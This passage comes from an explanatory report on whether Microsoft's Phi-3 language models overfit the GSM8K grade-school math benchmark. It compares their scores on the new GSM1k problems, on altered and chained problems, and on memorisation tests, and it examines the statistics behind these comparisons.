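Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who studied training on the test task, avoided having to draw that boundary by giving every model the same additional training of this kind before comparing scores. If phi-3-mini still led a rival afterwards, better data would be the more plausible explanation, but if the lead disappeared, it had probably come from more training on the task.

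The study does not provide this answer for Phi-3, because it covered only base models and Microsoft never released one for Phi-3.

Microsoft says openly that it trains its models on questions and answers. Abdin and colleagues write that such data had contributed significantly to the mathematical reasoning and academic performance of "previous models", which they do not name. For Phi-4 they gathered tens of millions of problems with solutions and checked them for overlap with the tests. Microsoft regards training on such problems as an ordinary way to teach a model.

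The case for calling the exercises teaching is strongest if they improve more than the model's test score. Gunasekar and colleagues report that training phi-1 on short exercises made it better at using Pygame and Tkinter, two programming libraries that the exercises did not include. They show selected examples but give no success rate, and the same paper includes examples of narrow learning. Phi-1 could write a neural network with three layers but failed when the prompt asked for four. It tended to succeed when the researchers added one line of code to the start of the prompt.

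Phi-4's results are similarly uneven. It beats GPT-4o, the model that generated much of its training material, on MATH and on a set of graduate-level science questions. On IFEval, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions, it scores 63.0, compared with 84.8 for GPT-4o and 57.9 for phi-3-medium. Abdin and colleagues attribute this weakness partly to synthetic data that focused on questions and reasoning.

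Whether such practice inflates a score therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. Practice can give a model real skill at grade-school word problems, but that skill is weak evidence for Microsoft's claim that phi-3-mini rivals Mixtral and GPT-3.5 overall. New arithmetic problems such as those in GSM1k can test the skill but not the overall claim.

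## What happened when Phi models were given new arithmetic problems

### How Scale AI built GSM1k

Scale AI hired annotators in the United States to write GSM1k, a set of new problems matching GSM8K, entirely by hand. The company showed them three GSM8K problems at a time and asked for a new one of similar difficulty. It banned chatbots and paraphrases of the examples, and told annotators not to use the same setting twice. In one GSM1k problem, a street guitarist breaks three strings a week, and the solver must work out how much the guitarist spends on strings in a year at $3 each.

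Every problem then went through three reviews. Experienced annotators checked that it was correct, properly formatted and suitable for grade school. Other annotators solved it without seeing the intended solution, and Scale AI discarded it if the answers differed. An internal quality team then audited the remaining problems. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 remained after the second review and 1,375 after the audit.

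To match GSM8K's difficulty, Zhang and colleagues estimated how many steps each GSM8K problem required by counting the calculations marked in its written solution. They then asked annotators to write problems with the same mix of step counts. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers, and language models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the team dropped problems until the answers were about the same size as GSM8K's. This left 1,205 problems.

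Several checks suggest that GSM1k is about as hard as GSM8K. In one, 19 annotators who had not written any of the problems saw groups of five, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, a difference that could easily be chance. In another, 14 annotators solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems may be slightly easier. However, a test this small could not detect a difference of a few percentage points, which is about the size of the effect later found for Phi-3.

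Strong models' results are better evidence. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored slightly higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and Google's Gemini Pro scored 79.3% on GSM1k and 79.2% on GSM8K. Gemini Pro is a particularly useful comparison because its GSM8K score is close to phi-3-mini's, so it had about as much room to fall if the new problems were harder.

### How the gap shrank between versions

The gap is a model's accuracy on GSM8K minus its accuracy on GSM1k, in percentage points. Zhang and colleagues published their first results in May 2024 and a final version in November. In both, the standard prompt showed the model five solved examples from GSM8K's training set before each question. The Phi-3 versions labeled "4k" and "128k" accept about 4,000 and 128,000 tokens of input.

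| Model | GSM8K and GSM1k, May 2024 | Gap | GSM8K and GSM1k, November 2024 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-3-mini-4k | 78.2 and 68.4 | 9.8 | 78.8 and 74.8 | 4.0 |
| phi-3-mini-128k | 74.1 and 68.3 | 5.8 | 75.7 and 74.6 | 1.1 |
| phi-3-medium-4k | not tested | | 87.4 and 85.4 | 2.0 |
| phi-3-medium-128k | not tested | | 86.9 and 82.5 | 4.4 |
| phi-2 | 56.9 and 49.5 | 7.4 | 56.6 and 50.4 | 6.3 |
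| phi-1.5 | not listed | | 32.4 and 27.4 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 and 69.0 | 6.2 | 75.2 and 69.0 | 6.2 |

Zhang and colleagues named Phi and Mistral as families with systematic overfitting in the abstract of the May version. They removed the names from the final abstract but still list both families in the main text. Their finding of overfitting covers the whole Phi line, and phi-2 and phi-1.5 have larger gaps than any Phi-3 model.

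Almost all of the change for phi-3-mini-4k came from its GSM1k score, which rose by 6.4 points while its GSM8K score rose by 0.6. Zhang and colleagues made two changes that could have affected the scores but do not report how much each one did. They raised the maximum length of an answer from 256 to 1,000 tokens, because some models were reaching the limit before they finished. They also revised the problem set, which shrank from 1,250 to 1,205 problems. At least four of the 50 sample problems printed in May are missing from the corrected list, and others have new wording.

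Removing 45 problems could not have had such a large effect on its own. Even if phi-3-mini-4k had failed all 45, dropping them would have raised its score only from 68.4% to 71.0%. The longer limit applied to both benchmarks, so it would have narrowed the gap only if the old limit had cut off more answers to the new problems than to the original ones.

Microsoft's June 2024 update to phi-3-mini is another possible cause, since Zhang and colleagues do not say which version they tested. The update cannot explain the whole pattern, because the gap for Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B also fell, from 9.2 to 2.0.

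Scale AI kept GSM1k private to keep it out of training data but has since published it, so anyone can now test Phi-3 on it with both answer limits. Publication does not affect the test for the original Phi-3 models, because Microsoft had already finished training them.

Llama 3 8B Instruct appears to have overfitted more than any Phi-3 model in the final table, but Scale AI may not have retested it, because its row is identical in both versions of the table. The base Llama 3 8B model has new figures and a gap of 5.4 points, so a gap the size of phi-3-mini's is not unique to Microsoft's models.

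### Whether the remaining gap could be chance

A two-proportion z-test compares the difference between two percentages with the difference that chance alone would typically produce. For phi-3-mini-4k in the final version, it works as follows:

1. The model solved about 1,039 of 1,319 GSM8K problems and 901 of 1,205 GSM1k problems, or 76.9% of the two sets combined.
2. If its true accuracy were the same on both, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.769 × 0.231 × (1/1,319 + 1/1,205)) = 0.0168, or about 1.7 points.
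3. The observed gap of 4.0 points is about 2.4 standard errors, so z is about 2.4.

If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large in either direction about 1.7% of the time (p = 0.017). The final table gives 0.009 for phi-3-mini-4k because its p-values are one-tailed, counting large gaps in only one direction, although Zhang and colleagues describe their test as two-tailed. For example, they give Gemini 1.5 Flash a p-value of 0.994 for a z of −2.5, whereas a two-tailed test would give about 0.012. Doubling the printed value for phi-3-mini-4k corrects the error.

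The gap is therefore probably not due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 7.3 points. Among the other Phi-3 models, the gap is statistically significant for medium-128k (two-tailed p ≈ 0.002) but not for medium-4k (p ≈ 0.13) or mini-128k (p ≈ 0.52).

All four gaps are positive, but they are not independent evidence, because the models are closely related and answered the same questions. If GSM1k happened to contain more of the kinds of problem that Phi-3 models tend to get wrong, all four gaps would be larger.

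### How the prompt changes the result

Zhang and colleagues also tested every model with an alternative prompt containing eight solved word problems that do not come from GSM8K. Each answer in the prompt ends with "The answer is" and a number. The table shows the final results for both prompts.

| Model | GSM1k score, standard prompt | Gap | GSM1k score, alternative prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
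| phi-3-mini-4k | 74.8 | 4.0 | 80.0 | 0.7 |
| phi-3-mini-128k | 74.6 | 1.1 | 78.3 | 3.5 |
| phi-3-medium-4k | 85.4 | 2.0 | 88.3 | 1.8 |
| phi-3-medium-128k | 82.5 | 4.4 | 87.6 | −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.0 | 0.9 | 75.9 | −1.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 63.0 | 3.0 | 66.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 69.0 | 6.2 | 75.1 | 2.3 |

The two Phi-3 models with significant gaps under the standard prompt have almost none under the alternative, while the gap for mini-128k triples. The average gap for the four Phi-3 models falls from 2.9 points to 1.4. The median gap for all 63 models in the study is 1.7 points under the standard prompt and 1.4 under the alternative, so Phi-3 is at most slightly above the middle. That median includes some very weak models, which have little room for a gap.

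The May result for phi-3-mini-4k was just as sensitive to the prompt, with a gap of 9.8 points under the standard prompt and 3.9 under the alternative. Zhang and colleagues suggested at the time that seeing GSM8K examples might make a model more likely to draw on memorised material. That would explain the results for mini-4k and medium-128k but not for mini-128k, whose gap was larger without GSM8K examples.

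For the final version, Zhang and colleagues put GSM8K examples into the format of the alternative prompt and tested the families with the largest gaps. The results varied considerably, even depending on which examples they chose. They also varied the number of examples in the standard prompt from one to ten, and the models did better on GSM8K than on the new problems at almost every setting. They conclude that the general pattern is robust but the exact figures are not. This matters for Phi-3, because the choice of prompt can move a gap by almost five points.

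Marking also adds uncertainty. The software takes the last number in a response as the answer and can mark "24.0" wrong when the correct answer is 24. When people extracted the answers from 11 models by hand, Claude 3 Opus's GSM8K score rose from 80.2% to 95.5%. Zhang and colleagues found no meaningful change in the gaps, but some moved by more than two points, which is as large as the gap for phi-3-medium-4k. None of the 11 was a Phi model.

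Phi-3-mini-4k kept most of its advantage in grade-school arithmetic on the new problems, which it could not have memorised. It solved 75% to 80% of them, depending on the prompt. It led Mixtral 8x7B by 12 to 14 points, compared with almost 18 in Microsoft's GSM8K results, and scored the same as GPT-3.5 or up to four points higher.

### Testing for memorisation

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs that models had seen the GSM8K test questions. A model that has often seen a particular question should assign a higher probability to each of its tokens, given those before it. The researchers measured this with the log-likelihood per character:

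(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token and c is the number of characters in the text. Dividing by c makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently. The result is normally negative, and a value closer to zero means the text was more predictable to the model.

Models with higher log-likelihoods tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). Zhang and colleagues call 0.36 a correlation in one place and r-squared, the square of a correlation, in others. If it were the square, the correlation would be 0.6. They also report a Kendall's tau, another measure of rank correlation, of 0.29, which fits a correlation of 0.36 better. If the correlation is 0.36, differences in log-likelihood account for only about 13% of the variation in how the models rank by gap.

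Several models do not fit the pattern:

- **Mixtral 8x22B** has the lowest log-likelihood and its chat version has the highest, yet their gaps are similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points.
- **Math-Shepherd**, a mathematics model built on Mistral 7B, has one of the largest gaps, at 7.2 points, but a relatively low log-likelihood. Its developers used synthetic data to train a second model that scored its reasoning steps. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this process passed on information about GSM8K solutions without the questions themselves.
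- **Llemma**, a family of mathematics models with public training data, has high log-likelihoods and almost no gap. Its developers found a very small number of GSM8K examples in the data, which evidently did little to raise its score.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination probably explains only part of the overfitting. They suggest that developers may also have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chosen which saved copy of a model to release based on its benchmark score.

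Even the partial link to contamination is uncertain, because training on thousands of exercises in GSM8K's style would also make GSM8K questions more predictable to a model that had never seen them. A stronger test would check whether each model predicts GSM8K questions better than GSM1k questions, which share the style but were new. The published correlation is across the models as a group, so it does not establish whether Phi-3 in particular had memorised the test.

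The following calculation illustrates how much memorisation it would take to produce phi-3-mini-4k's gap, but does not estimate how much occurred. If the model recalled the answers to a share m of the GSM8K test and solved the rest at its GSM1k accuracy of 74.8%, its GSM8K score would be m + (1 − m) × 0.748. Setting this equal to the actual score of 0.788 gives m = 0.16, or about 210 of the 1,319 questions. The model could have solved most of those anyway, so recall would have added only about 53 correct answers. With the alternative prompt, the same calculation gives m = 0.035, or about 46 questions.

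### Altered and chained problems

Other researchers have tested Phi-3 by modifying GSM8K questions instead of writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates whose names and numbers could vary. They generated 50 versions of each question and compared each model's average score on these versions with its GSM8K score. Phi-3-mini's score fell by 3.0 points, and phi-3-small's and phi-3-medium's each fell by 4.8. Llama 3 8B lost 1.3 points, Google's Gemma 2 9B lost 6.2 and an early Mistral 7B chat model lost 9.2.

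Mirzadeh and colleagues consider contamination one possible explanation. Changing only the numbers should expose memorised answers, but it gave mixed results for Phi-3. Phi-3-medium scored 89.0% on the 100 original questions and averaged the same with new numbers, while Phi-3-small fell from 89.0% to 83.7%. Phi-3-medium's score fell to 82.5% when both the names and the numbers changed.

Altered questions keep the original's sequence of steps, so a model that had memorised the method could still do well. They can also be harder than the originals, so a lower score doesn't necessarily show memorisation. In the example that Mirzadeh and colleagues print, a child has 62 toys in the original question and between 100 and 500 in the altered versions. The researchers say the models can handle numbers in the ranges they used.

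They also added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, a man picks kiwis, five of which are smaller than average, and some models wrongly subtract those five. Phi-3-mini-128k's score fell by 65.7 points, the largest drop among the 21 models shown. Phi-3-medium lost 57.8 points, about the same as Llama 3 8B's 57.4, while GPT-4o lost 32.0.

In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) built a test called Compositional GSM by linking pairs of GSM8K questions so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. A model that solves 80% of the first questions and 80% of the second questions separately should solve about 64% of the pairs (0.8 × 0.8). Phi-3-mini-4k fell further below its expected score than any of the other 22 models, including Gemma 2 9B, which fell 37.3 points short.

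These large failures show that a model can score high on GSM8K and still have serious weaknesses, but they do not measure overfitting as GSM1k does. The problems also require a model to ignore a distracting clause or carry an answer into another problem, and a model that had never seen GSM8K could lack those skills too. Hosseini and colleagues also tested the models on single questions with one number changed. Most models scored about the same as on the originals, so the researchers attribute the failures on linked pairs to distraction and poor reasoning on the second question, not to leaked test questions.

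They did find that training can improve a benchmark score without improving the broader skill. When they trained Gemma 2 27B on solutions to GSM8K's training problems, its scores on both GSM8K and the linked pairs rose for the first 100 steps. By 400 steps, its GSM8K score had risen further, but its score on the pairs had fallen. They did not repeat the experiment with Phi-3.
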